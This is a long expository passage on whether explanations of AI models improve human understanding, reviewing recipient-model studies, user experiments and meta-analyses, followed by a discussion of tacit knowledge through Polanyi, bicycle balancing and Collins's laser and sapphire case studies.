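Both approaches assume that the recipient attends to fine differences, but much psychological research suggests that people prefer not to. Broniatowski (2021) draws on fuzzy-trace theory in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American standards agency NIST. According to this theory, people store a piece of information in several forms at once. One is a verbatim record, such as "a 6% chance of rain", and the others are gists,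 such as "essentially no chance of rain". When people make a decision, they tend to use the least precise form that still makes a meaningful distinction.

A gist can be less precise than the numbers and still reflect more insight. Suppose two programs classify equal numbers of malicious and harmless online accounts, and one is right 52.4% of the time and the other only 26.7%. A novice would choose the first. A computer scientist would see that the first has "essentially no" accuracy, since a coin toss would do about as well, and that the second is useful because reversing all its answers would make them right 73.3% of the time.

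The same information can also give two competent people different gists. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a system advises a doctor against antibiotics because the chance of a bacterial infection is only 5% to 10%. One doctor might think antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping and could cause side effects. Another might decide it's "better to be safe than sorry" and prescribe them anyway. A list of the system's coefficients would explain how it arrived at the figure, but would not determine which gist the doctor forms.

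In the toaster example, if the map's similarity to the quill drawing fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the saliency-map theory predicts that the recipient's belief in quill would fall from 0.83 to 0.76. On the gist account, she might sum up both maps as "it was looking at the feathery bit" and give the same answer. Both accounts could be right, because if each person has a different threshold for changing her mind, the average over a crowd will still change smoothly. But a recipient model for one doctor would need to contain the categories she will use, which are hard to know in advance.

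### Modelling the steps of a person's reasoning

Some recent recipient models try to reproduce the steps a person takes to reach an answer. For *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI model's outputs from five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. The students who saw feature attributions, drawn as bars for or against an output, all roughly added up the bars. Others saw bars that showed only how important each feature was, without a direction, and used several strategies. One student misread the explanation by looking for patterns in the bars alone and ignoring the wine's actual values. Another became confused and stopped using the explanation.

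They then wrote each strategy as a small program with a human-like memory. To predict the AI model's output for a new wine, a simulated person recalls earlier wines and gives each one a weight:

weight = exp(−α × distance) / √(time since she saw it)

The top of the fraction is another version of Shepard's law, with α in place of k, and the bottom represents forgetting. Suppose she remembers two wines. The AI model gave label 2 to one that closely resembles the new wine (0.8 on the top line), but she saw it four minutes ago, so its weight is 0.8/2 = 0.4. It gave label 1 to a less similar one (0.3), which she saw a minute ago, so its weight is 0.3. She will answer "label 2" with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 0.57. Without forgetting, the probability would have been 0.73.

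Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted these programs to the answers of 335 people recruited online. For people who saw feature attributions, the programs assigned a typical probability of about 0.73 to the answers people chose, compared with about 0.65 for the best of three general-purpose machine-learning methods. However, CoAX has more adjustable numbers, and the simpler method scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure that penalises them (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). For people who saw undirected bars or no explanation, CoAX did slightly better even on this measure.

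The paper also reports high correlations between group averages, which are much easier to match than individual answers. On one of the three datasets, the one on people's incomes, the accuracy of simulated participants correlated with that of real ones at 0.95 across combinations of explanation and strategy, and at 0.99 when the researchers combined the strategies. The simulated participants' values for memory and attention also came from the same real people they were supposed to match, although the range of values was the same for all three datasets. Yang and colleagues used a harder test in this respect, because they predicted the answers for each image after fitting k to the other 88.

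A companion paper by the same researchers adds a theory of how people choose a strategy. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, assume that people weigh the chance of being right against the time it takes:

value = chance of being right − γ × expected seconds

With γ at 0.02, a person would accept up to four percentage points less accuracy to save two seconds. In one condition, the simulated participants made a similar trade, preferring a strategy that took 9.1 seconds to a slightly more accurate one that took 11.1. The study's 340 real participants saw either the weights of a linear formula, a short decision tree or a mixture. Across 12 conditions, simulated and real accuracy correlated at 0.91 when the task was to predict the AI model's output. For the harder task of finding a change to the input that would alter the output, such as what would have got a rejected applicant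 a loan, the correlation was only 0.72, and the typical gap between them rose from 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points.

Both studies dealt with b partly by keeping it small. The researchers chose subjects such as wine chemistry, which few participants would know much about, and replaced labels like "poor quality" with neutral ones. They also excluded people who failed a comprehension test, 165 in the first study and 300 in the second. The resulting recipient models describe attentive people with little relevant knowledge. A radiologist has the relevant knowledge, which matters most for reading an X-ray, and she may not use the same strategies as the students.

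### Simulated recipients

Researchers can run experiments on a recipient model instead of on people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to simulate 100 people in each of many conditions and varied the number of features from one to nine. With more features, the simulated people got worse at predicting the AI model without an explanation, but better with feature attributions. The researchers present such results only as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions require studies with real people.

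A quicker method is to ask a language model to answer as a participant would. *Rules or Weights?* mentions work by Fiori and co-authors in which a language model could "loosely" approximate people's understanding of explanations in ordinary language. Studies of other tasks give reasons for caution. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that prevented it from simulating them accurately. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer language models may do better, and Gröner and Chiou treat their study as a case analysis rather than a general judgement of the method.

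*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general problem. When the researchers made small changes to a question's wording that greatly changed its meaning, language models' answers differed notably from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, a language model further trained on participants' responses in psychological studies. The problem would be serious for research on explanations, because "your debts were too high" and "your debts were too high for your income" differ by only three words but describe different rules.

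Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a language model against human responses for every new use, but this would require collecting much of the data that the model was supposed to replace. It might be more practical to use AI for only one step of the prediction. Yang and colleagues suggest that their theory would be more useful if a program could approximate the drawings that people make, leaving the formula to predict what follows from them. Researchers could check such a program against the drawings that the 137 people have already made on the 89 images.

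## Do explanations improve people's understanding in experiments?

Researchers have tested explanations of AI models on thousands of people, with mixed results. One difficulty is that they have measured different things. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and sorted the measurements into six groups. Five kinds of measurement come up most often in the dispute over whether explanations work. A loan officer at the bank could take all five tests:

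| What researchers measure | What the loan officer has to do |
|---|---|
| Predicting the AI model (simulatability) | Say whether it will recommend a loan for a new applicant |
| Answering what-if questions | Say whether it would still refuse this applicant if his debts were £10,000 lower |
| Deciding better | Lend to more of the people who will repay and fewer of those who won't |
| Catching errors | Notice that the AI model has refused someone who would have repaid |
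| Reporting understanding | Rate how well she understands the AI model, say from 1 to 7 |

A person can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. An officer who has memorised the AI model's formula can predict every recommendation, but if she follows them all, she will catch none of the model's errors. A colleague who doesn't know how the model works but knows the local businesses might catch several. The officers' ratings of their own understanding would not be much help in distinguishing them, because people readily overestimate how well they understand how things work.

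### Visible formulas and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found this kind of split in an early series of four preregistered experiments. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. In the first experiment, all 1,250 participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all except a control group saw the same predicted price. The groups that saw the prediction differed only in whether the formula used two of the facts (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or all eight, and in whether the screen showed its coefficients.

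After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the formula would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature formula followed theirs. Following the predictions would have helped, because the formula was more accurate than the participants.

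The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected these mistakes less than people who could not. An invented formula shows how this might happen:

price = $1,000 × square feet + $300,000 × bathrooms

For a one-bedroom apartment of 700 square feet with three bathrooms, the formula gives $1.6 million. Someone who does this arithmetic has predicted the formula's output perfectly, but doing it gives her no reason to question whether anyone would pay $600,000 for two extra bathrooms.

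The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole, and had much the same results. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the prediction as well as afterwards, so that the researchers could calculate how far they moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (prediction − first estimate)

A person who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.6 million and settles on $1.15 million has a weight of 0.25. The weights also did not differ meaningfully between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one. However, people who saw the coefficients corrected the formula's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked properly at the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared when participants read a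 note pointing out the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra detail probably overloaded people and made them overlook the odd combination of rooms.

### Predicting an AI model from explanations

A linear formula is its own explanation, but for more complicated AI models, researchers have to test explanation methods such as LIME, and it is easy to design the test badly. If people see a LIME explanation of the same case whose output they have to predict, they can read off the answer, because LIME displays an estimated probability for each output. If the AI model is usually right, they can also succeed by ignoring the model and giving the correct answer themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by explaining one set of cases, testing people on others, and balancing the cases so that people could not succeed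 by always giving the correct answer.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they made more than 2,100 predictions. One AI model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples, predicted the AI model's output for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations added, and then made another round of predictions. In the counterfactual test, the student saw a case and the AI model's output for it, and predicted the output for an edited version. When the student was also given an explanation, it was about the original case.

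They tested four kinds of explanation besides LIME. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, the prototype method points to a similar typical case, and the decision-boundary method lists edits that would reverse the output. A composite combined all of these. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. It presents the same data twice, divided first by subject and then by type of test.

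| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant: LIME's on incomes (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce one false positive in twenty on average, so two is weak evidence of a real effect. But each combination of method and subject had only about four students, and the margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement of five points.

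The counterfactual column is the most encouraging, since all five changes are positive and average about six points, while the forward changes average almost nothing. That would make sense if people learn from an explanation only about one case and others close to it. In the forward test, students also had to remember the examples, because they could not look back at them while predicting. Some of the gain may come from practice, though, since no group repeated the test without explanations. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a later design that alternates training and testing to reduce the memory problem. It also describes an earlier study of an AI model that answered questions about pictures, in which highlighting parts of the image did not help people predict the model's answers.

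The students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They gave the composite some of the highest marks for quality, though it produced no clear improvement, and in the counterfactual test their ratings did not predict which explanations had helped.

### Measuring what a person has concluded

One possible reason for such weak results is that people draw the wrong lessons from correct explanations. Somebody who has seen a few highlighted film reviews may decide that the AI model "pays attention to emotional words". Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, devised a way of checking conclusions like this one. They rewrite the conclusion as a rule that specifies which words it applies to and what range their feature attributions should fall in. Three numbers then describe the rule:

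coverage = share of all words that the rule applies to
validity = share of those words whose attribution is in the predicted range
sharpness = 1 − the chance that a randomly chosen word's attribution is in that range

In their example, SHAP gives the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48 in a positive review. A reader might infer that words more positive than "memorable" always matter at least as much, so their attributions lie between 0.48 and 1. This rule has a sharpness of 99.8%, because very few words have attributions that high. But its coverage is 1.6% and its validity only 3.1%. In 10,000 words of reviews, it would apply to 160 and be right for about five. If the reader widens the range to between −0.01 and 1, validity rises to 90.4%, mainly because the rule is much less specific, and sharpness falls to 28.6%.

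Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word. On 1,910 held-out sentences, the rules had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. That sharpness means a random attribution would have satisfied the rules about 74% of the time, so three hours of expert work improved on chance by about 15 points. Less careful methods did worse. Rules based on ten explanations, more than many people would look at, nearly always had a validity below 80%. Rules that began from a belief about how a sensible AI model ought to behave also did badly.

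Zhou and colleagues take these results to suggest that poor understanding of the explanations may be a major reason why studies like Hase and Bansal's found so little benefit. They wrote the rules themselves, so they did not test this on participants. ExSum also scores only understanding that someone can express as a rule. A loan officer who had learnt from long practice to predict the bank's AI model, but couldn't say how, would have no rules to score. And because the rules describe attributions, someone could write excellent rules and still be unable to add up the attributions to predict the model's output.

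### Reading an AI model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. These traces are in ordinary language, unlike a chart of attributions. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies, each of a different kind of text: raw traces from the language model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations produced afterwards, and traces generated by an algorithm so that every step was verifiably correct. Participants rated the raw traces hardest to interpret on every scale and the algorithm's traces easiest, with the summaries and later explanations in between. The ratings supported the researchers' hypothesis that the traces which most improve a model's accuracy are no easier for people to interpret and take more mental effort to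 read.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a language model divide its reasoning into self-contained steps that a user could check and correct one at a time. The model did as well on mathematical problems as it did with an ordinary chain of thought, and users rated the new format as significantly more useful and easier to use. But like the ratings of DeepSeek's traces, these ratings show only what people thought of the text, and Hase and Bansal's students also thought well of explanations that hardly helped them.

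A reader may follow every sentence of a trace and still be wrong about what produced the answer. Suppose a language model assesses the loan applicant and writes that his income is good but his debts are high, so the bank should refuse him. Most readers would assume that the sentence about debts led to the refusal. A researcher can test this by deleting or changing that sentence and letting the model continue from there. If it still refuses him on the same grounds, the sentence probably made little difference. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) used a similar causal analysis, intervening on individual steps, and concluded that people get the wrong story from these texts. A tidier text won't necessarily fix the problem, and could make it worse if a plausible story discourages the reader from checking.

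### Averages over many experiments

The most widely cited evidence that explanations do little is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments). It reports 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. One experiment can contribute several effect sizes if it tests several conditions or measures several outcomes. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 (38%) came from conditions with an explanation. Guo and colleagues instead describe the meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, roughly half of which provided explanations.

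The results are given in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.6 is a difference of 6 points. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with an explanation (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.73) and 0.65 without one (0.52 to 0.78).

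Treating the two estimates as independent gives a difference of −0.03, with a confidence interval of about −0.20 to 0.14, so a large average benefit is unlikely, at least for the kinds of explanation and task in these experiments. But the comparison is mostly between different experiments, and those with explanations may have had harder tasks or better AI models. It also groups all kinds of explanation together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on other features of the experiment, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

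The same team's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Unlike the earlier analysis, it found a larger gain over people alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The team ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and describes them as exploratory. This result would remain significant after a correction for twenty tests. A bigger problem than chance is again that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

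If the change is real, it may come more from the kind of explanation than from better design. A saliency map shows a doctor which parts of an image influenced an AI model's output. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis may mention symptoms to look for or a disease she had forgotten, and she can use these facts even if they had nothing to do with how the chatbot reached its answer. The explanation would then improve her decisions without improving her understanding of the AI model.

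### Do explanations do little, or were they badly matched?

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) suggest that researchers may wish to emphasize explanations less and study how people and AI should divide the work. Many others think the experiments gave people explanations they could not use, or set tasks that those explanations did not help with.

Some evidence supports the second view. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw an AI model's predictions, sometimes with a description of how accurate it was on that type of case. The model was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model's help, so they would have done better to copy it. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest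 that people who know a subject are also better at judging when to trust the model. An experiment on hotel reviews could therefore miss a benefit that would appear with birds.

In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) similarly argue from research on education that explanations are more likely to help people learn if they are tailored to what those people already know, and that people do not always like the explanations that help them. An average result can also hide the effect of how well an explanation suits the person. In the saliency-map study by Yang and colleagues, for example, some of the maps made people worse at predicting the AI model.

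The apartment experiments are weaker support than they first appear. The note about unusual apartments removed the harm done by showing the coefficients, but it did not explain the formula, and people who saw both the note and the coefficients did only about as well as people who saw no coefficients. The mismatch view is also too easy to invoke after a failure. If LIME helps with incomes but not with film reviews, anyone can then say that LIME suits tables better than text.

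The match has to be predicted in advance to count as evidence. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a method that might do this, in which a program is trained to do the participants' task with the help of a given explanation. In comparisons with user studies on three tasks, the program did better with explanations that people could use than with those they couldn't. Such a program can show that an explanation contains the information the task requires, but not that a person will notice it.

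An experiment to distinguish between the two views would start with a task on which people have room to improve. Diagnosis from chest X-rays may be one, since Guo and colleagues estimate that the information about individual patients could raise an ideal agent's score by about a quarter. The researchers would use simulations to choose one explanation that should help with the task and one that should not, and would register that prediction. They would then randomly assign participants to see the AI model's predictions alone, with the first explanation, or with the second. Finally, they would check that participants could interpret what they saw, and score their decisions.

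If only the matched explanation helped, and the result held for other tasks, poor matching would be a good account of the earlier failures. If both helped equally, the benefit probably came from making people slow down and look harder. If people understood the matched explanation and had room to improve, but still decided no better, that would be evidence that explanations do little. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 250 in the first apartment experiment.

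## What do people know that they cannot state?

Polanyi thought that skilled people are generally like the loan officer who has learnt to predict the bank's AI model but can't say how. A swimmer may not know how he keeps afloat, or may be completely wrong about it, and still swim well. Polanyi concludes that the swimmer knows how to make the right movements, because he makes them every time, even though he can't tell anyone what they are.

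### Polanyi's argument

Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of what she is attending to, and subsidiary awareness of what she relies on while attending to it. One of his examples is somebody learning to find his way blindfold with a stick. At first he notices the stick jerking against his palm. With practice he instead feels the end of the stick hitting a kerb or a wall. He still relies on the jerks, but he now attends from them to the objects that cause them. Polanyi calls this process integration, and he counts knowledge as tacit to the extent that it has this structure.

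On this account, people can state what they attend to but are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, yet any description they gave of him would probably fit millions of strangers. In Polanyi's day, the British police had 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

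Polanyi also holds that nobody can treat the same thing in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball will miss the stroke. If someone says "table" twenty times while attending to the movements of her lips and tongue, the word will lose its meaning for her. Polanyi thinks that if a performer could attend completely to the elements of a skill, the performance would stop.

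This is a limit on doing two things at once, so it shows less than it may seem to. A pianist can stop playing, work out the fingering, write it above the notes and play the passage fluently the next day. Polanyi agrees that analysis can help, provided the performer puts the pieces back together afterwards.

He found experimental support in the work of the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. In another experiment, people learnt to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. Both results suggest that people can use a pattern they cannot report. But such knowledge doesn't have to stay tacit. The experimenters could have told the first group which syllables to watch for,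 and in a similar study some people noticed the pattern and avoided the shocks deliberately.

The last step extends the argument to language, and Polanyi bases his claim that all understanding is tacit on it. A radiologist who reads "shadow in the left lower lobe" focuses on the lung and relies on the words without focusing on them. Even a complete written account of a skill would therefore depend on the reader's ability to use it. The regress arguments of Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein are based on the same difficulty.

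Not all understanding, though, probably has the structure that Polanyi describes. People recognise a friend by his features, but it is hard to name any similar clues they use to see that a postbox is red. If every act of recognition relied on a clue, people would also have to recognise that clue, presumably by using another. The theory is more convincing for faces and physical skills than for all knowledge.

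### The weak and the strong reading

Polanyi calls knowledge of this kind "unspecifiable", which can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that the performer can't state what she knows but an observer could, and the strong reading is that nobody could. *Tacit Knowing: What it is and Why it Matters* (Malik, 2021) takes this distinction from Georg Hans Neuweg's research and illustrates the weak reading with a physicist who works out the laws a cyclist unknowingly follows. The weak reading is compatible with intellectualism, since the physicist has turned the cyclist's knowing how into statements.

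Malik thinks that Polanyi held the strong view. *Tacit Knowledge*, a paper from the London School of Economics (LSE), finds both the strong and the weak view in Polanyi's main book, *Personal Knowledge*. Polanyi writes there that a skilled performer observes rules that are "not known as such to the person following them", which implies that someone else could discover them. He also says that science still relies on connoisseurs only where nobody has managed to replace them with a measurement. Yet he says that the rules behind many technical processes "can rarely be completely specified", and then only after a great deal of research. The LSE paper suggests that he used the strong view to impress people and kept the weak one as a safe position to retreat to.

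Polanyi's 1962 paper has the same ambiguity. He allows that a motion study, which breaks a skill down into separate movements, might reveal how people balance on a bicycle. He says this would not contradict him, because people could ride before anyone knew how they balanced. That defence needs only the weak reading. He adds that motion studies are always incomplete, since a learner who has mastered each movement must still discover the knack of combining them. This is a good reason to think that a list of movements won't teach the skill, but it doesn't show that nobody could describe how the movements combine. For a bicycle in a steady turn, a physicist can describe much of this in one line.

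On the weak reading, a researcher could estimate a recipient's tacit knowledge from her decisions, like any other part of b. Only the strong reading implies that researchers could never estimate some of b.

### Balancing a bicycle

A cyclist in a bend leans inwards. Gravity tends to pull her further over, and the turn tends to throw her back upright. If she is to hold a steady lean, the two effects must cancel:

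m × g × h × sin α = m × (v² / r) × h × cos α

Here m is the mass of the rider and bicycle, h is the height of their centre of mass above the road, v is her speed, r is the radius of the curve, α is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The mass and height drop out, which leaves

r = v² / (g × tan α)

For small angles, tan α is almost proportional to α, so this is the rule Polanyi gave. At a lean of 5°, g × tan α is 0.858, so the radius is 25/0.858, or about 29 metres, at 5 metres per second, and 6.25/0.858, or about 7 metres, at half that speed. A slow rider has to turn the handlebars much further to correct the same lean, which is partly why beginners wobble.

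If she has tipped by accident, a curve of 29 metres will only stop her from tipping further. To come upright, she has to steer more tightly. At the same speed, a curve of 20 metres would balance a lean of about 7°. She is leaning less than that, so the tighter curve pushes her back up.

Malik says that the cyclist obeys the laws of physics without knowing them, and that her competence is itself a kind of knowledge. That may be right, but the competence can't consist in obeying those laws, because a riderless bicycle rolling round a bend obeys them too. The rider's knowledge must have more to do with when and how far to move the handlebars, and she may be wrong about that as well. Many people who cycle every day have never noticed that, to turn right, they first steer slightly to the left, which tips the bicycle to the right.

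The formula would not help a beginner either. If the centre of mass is a metre above the road and she topples like a weight on the end of a stick, her lean will grow from 5° to 10° in about 0.4 seconds unless she corrects it. In that time she would have to estimate her speed and lean, work out the radius of the curve and steer it. She learns to ride by practising until she responds quickly enough without calculating.

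A computer is fast enough to calculate. It could balance a bicycle with a rule such as

1/r = k × α + d × (rate of change of α)

The first term steers the bicycle into the lean, more sharply the further it tips, and the second stops it swaying from side to side. With α in radians, k must be greater than g/v², or about 0.39 at 5 metres per second. At a lean of 5°, the bicycle must therefore steer a tighter curve than the 29-metre one calculated earlier. Engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves using control rules of this kind. So for balancing, at least, people can write instructions that a machine can execute.

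It is harder to settle whether the text also states what the cyclist knows. The LSE paper describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that it would. Fodor accepts that a person can know how to do something without being able to explain it, but he holds that there must be an explanation. If a machine simulates her behaviour perfectly, and somebody can translate its program into English, he concludes that the translation states her tacit knowledge. The LSE paper replies that similar behaviour can have different causes. A mechanical watch and a quartz watch both tell the time, but taking one apart would teach you little about the other. Likewise, the cyclist may respond to her sense of balance and the pressure of the saddle, without anything in her brain corresponding to k or d. Physiologists would have to study her to find out, and the control rule gives no reason to think they would fail.

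### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

A laboratory is a better place than a cycling lesson to find out how much of a skill a text can convey, because scientists expect other scientists to learn from what they write. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied the spread of a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. Its builders had to produce an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure, where the current tends to form an arc instead. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970, two years after getting it to work. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked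 or didn't.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had telephoned, visited or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve links he traced involved a person moving to another laboratory for some time. Scientists twice failed after learning from a person who "had all the particulars" but had not built a laser himself.

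Some of the reasons were ordinary. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian team said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. Even people who wanted to help could mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

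The study doesn't show that the skill was impossible to write down. Laboratories that could telephone an expert had little reason to keep working from the articles, and Collins says he can't rule out that somebody might succeed from published sources. He also considers the field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was so new that scientists had picked up little of the relevant knowledge during their training. One later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned the authors, then changed the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. When Collins published, he did not yet know whether the laboratory's laser would work.

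The story of the electrodes suggests that at least some of the missing knowledge could have been stated in a sentence, such as "banister rail will do". Collins had not set out to find knowledge that nobody could state. He recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he had never heard of Polanyi until one of the journal's referees told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

A later case involved less secrecy but still took a good deal of personal contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes physicists who wanted to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. They used the quality factor, Q, which is higher the longer the vibration lasts. A group in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million some twenty years earlier, but nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million. The main difficulty was the suspension. The crystal hangs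 in a loop of thread or wire, and energy that leaks into the loop makes the measured Q too low.

Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow group still couldn't measure a high Q. He returned for another week in 1999, when they spent 90 hours in the laboratory and measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so he had evidently learnt something he could use elsewhere.

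Collins lists five things people can pass on through such contact: tricks the expert has kept secret, details he didn't think to mention, things he can only point at, habits whose importance neither party recognises, and abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people acquire by unconscious imitation. The fourth is a slightly odd kind of knowledge. Early TEA lasers worked only if a certain electrical lead was short, and some scientists made it short only because they were copying a design that had a short one. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that nobody involved seems to have known anything about the lead. The builders were not responding to its length, and would presumably have copied a long one just as faithfully.

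### Collins's three kinds

In his 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins reduced the list to three kinds, which differ in how strongly they resist being made explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe but haven't, for social or practical reasons. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Each kind creates a different problem for codification:

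| Kind | A text that describes it | A text that a person can learn it from | A text that a machine can execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational (how precise the electrodes must be) | Possible, but missing | Possible once somebody has written the first | Possible if the task itself can be automated |
| Somatic (balancing a bicycle) | Possible | Not without practice | Possible |
| Collective (riding in traffic) | Always incomplete | Not without taking part | Not foreseeable, according to Collins |

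Collins now thinks much of what the laser builders knew was relational. He says such knowledge is tacit for "no deep reason" and that people can make it explicit a bit at a time. Writing it all down at once is harder, because a new experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, and the writer has to guess which ones the reader lacks. Explanations of AI models often fail in the same way. For example, a bank might show an applicant a feature attribution without saying whom it compared him with, though it could easily have told him.

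Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, gives relational tacit knowledge more importance than Collins does, because it exposes ambiguities in the contrast between tacit and explicit. A trade secret, for example, is explicit for those who share it and tacit for everyone else. So the same article could give complete instructions to one laboratory and be useless to another.

Written instructions alone fail to teach somatic knowledge. A beginner can read how to balance a bicycle but can't respond quickly enough until she has practised. Collins argues that such limits come from human bodies and have little to do with the nature of knowledge. He gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where a rider who tips from 5° to 10° in 0.4 seconds on Earth would take about a second because gravity is weaker. In still weaker gravity, she might have time to follow written instructions. Similarly,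 he says, typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they learnt as beginners, but an automatic typing machine could follow rules at full speed.

This is a useful point about the task, but anyone training cyclists or typists has to work with the bodies people have. It also matters for recipient models. A radiologist can't slow down her own perception to see which features of a scan she responds to, but an experimenter could alter the scan and record how her judgement changes.

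Collective knowledge is the hardest kind for Collins to explain, and the one he cares most about. A cyclist in traffic has to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way or looking for a parking space, and which official rules people in that town actually follow. A traffic code can cover only some of this, because what counts as riding correctly depends partly on what other road users expect, which varies by place and changes over time. Collins makes a similar point about the master baker whose work the bread machine was meant to copy. How far a loaf can differ from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the society that eats it.

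Collins says that collective knowledge can't be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he has no proof that it must stay tacit. He accepts that some genius might produce a scientific explanation of social life tomorrow. He compares social life to gravity, whose effects people could observe long before anyone explained what it was.

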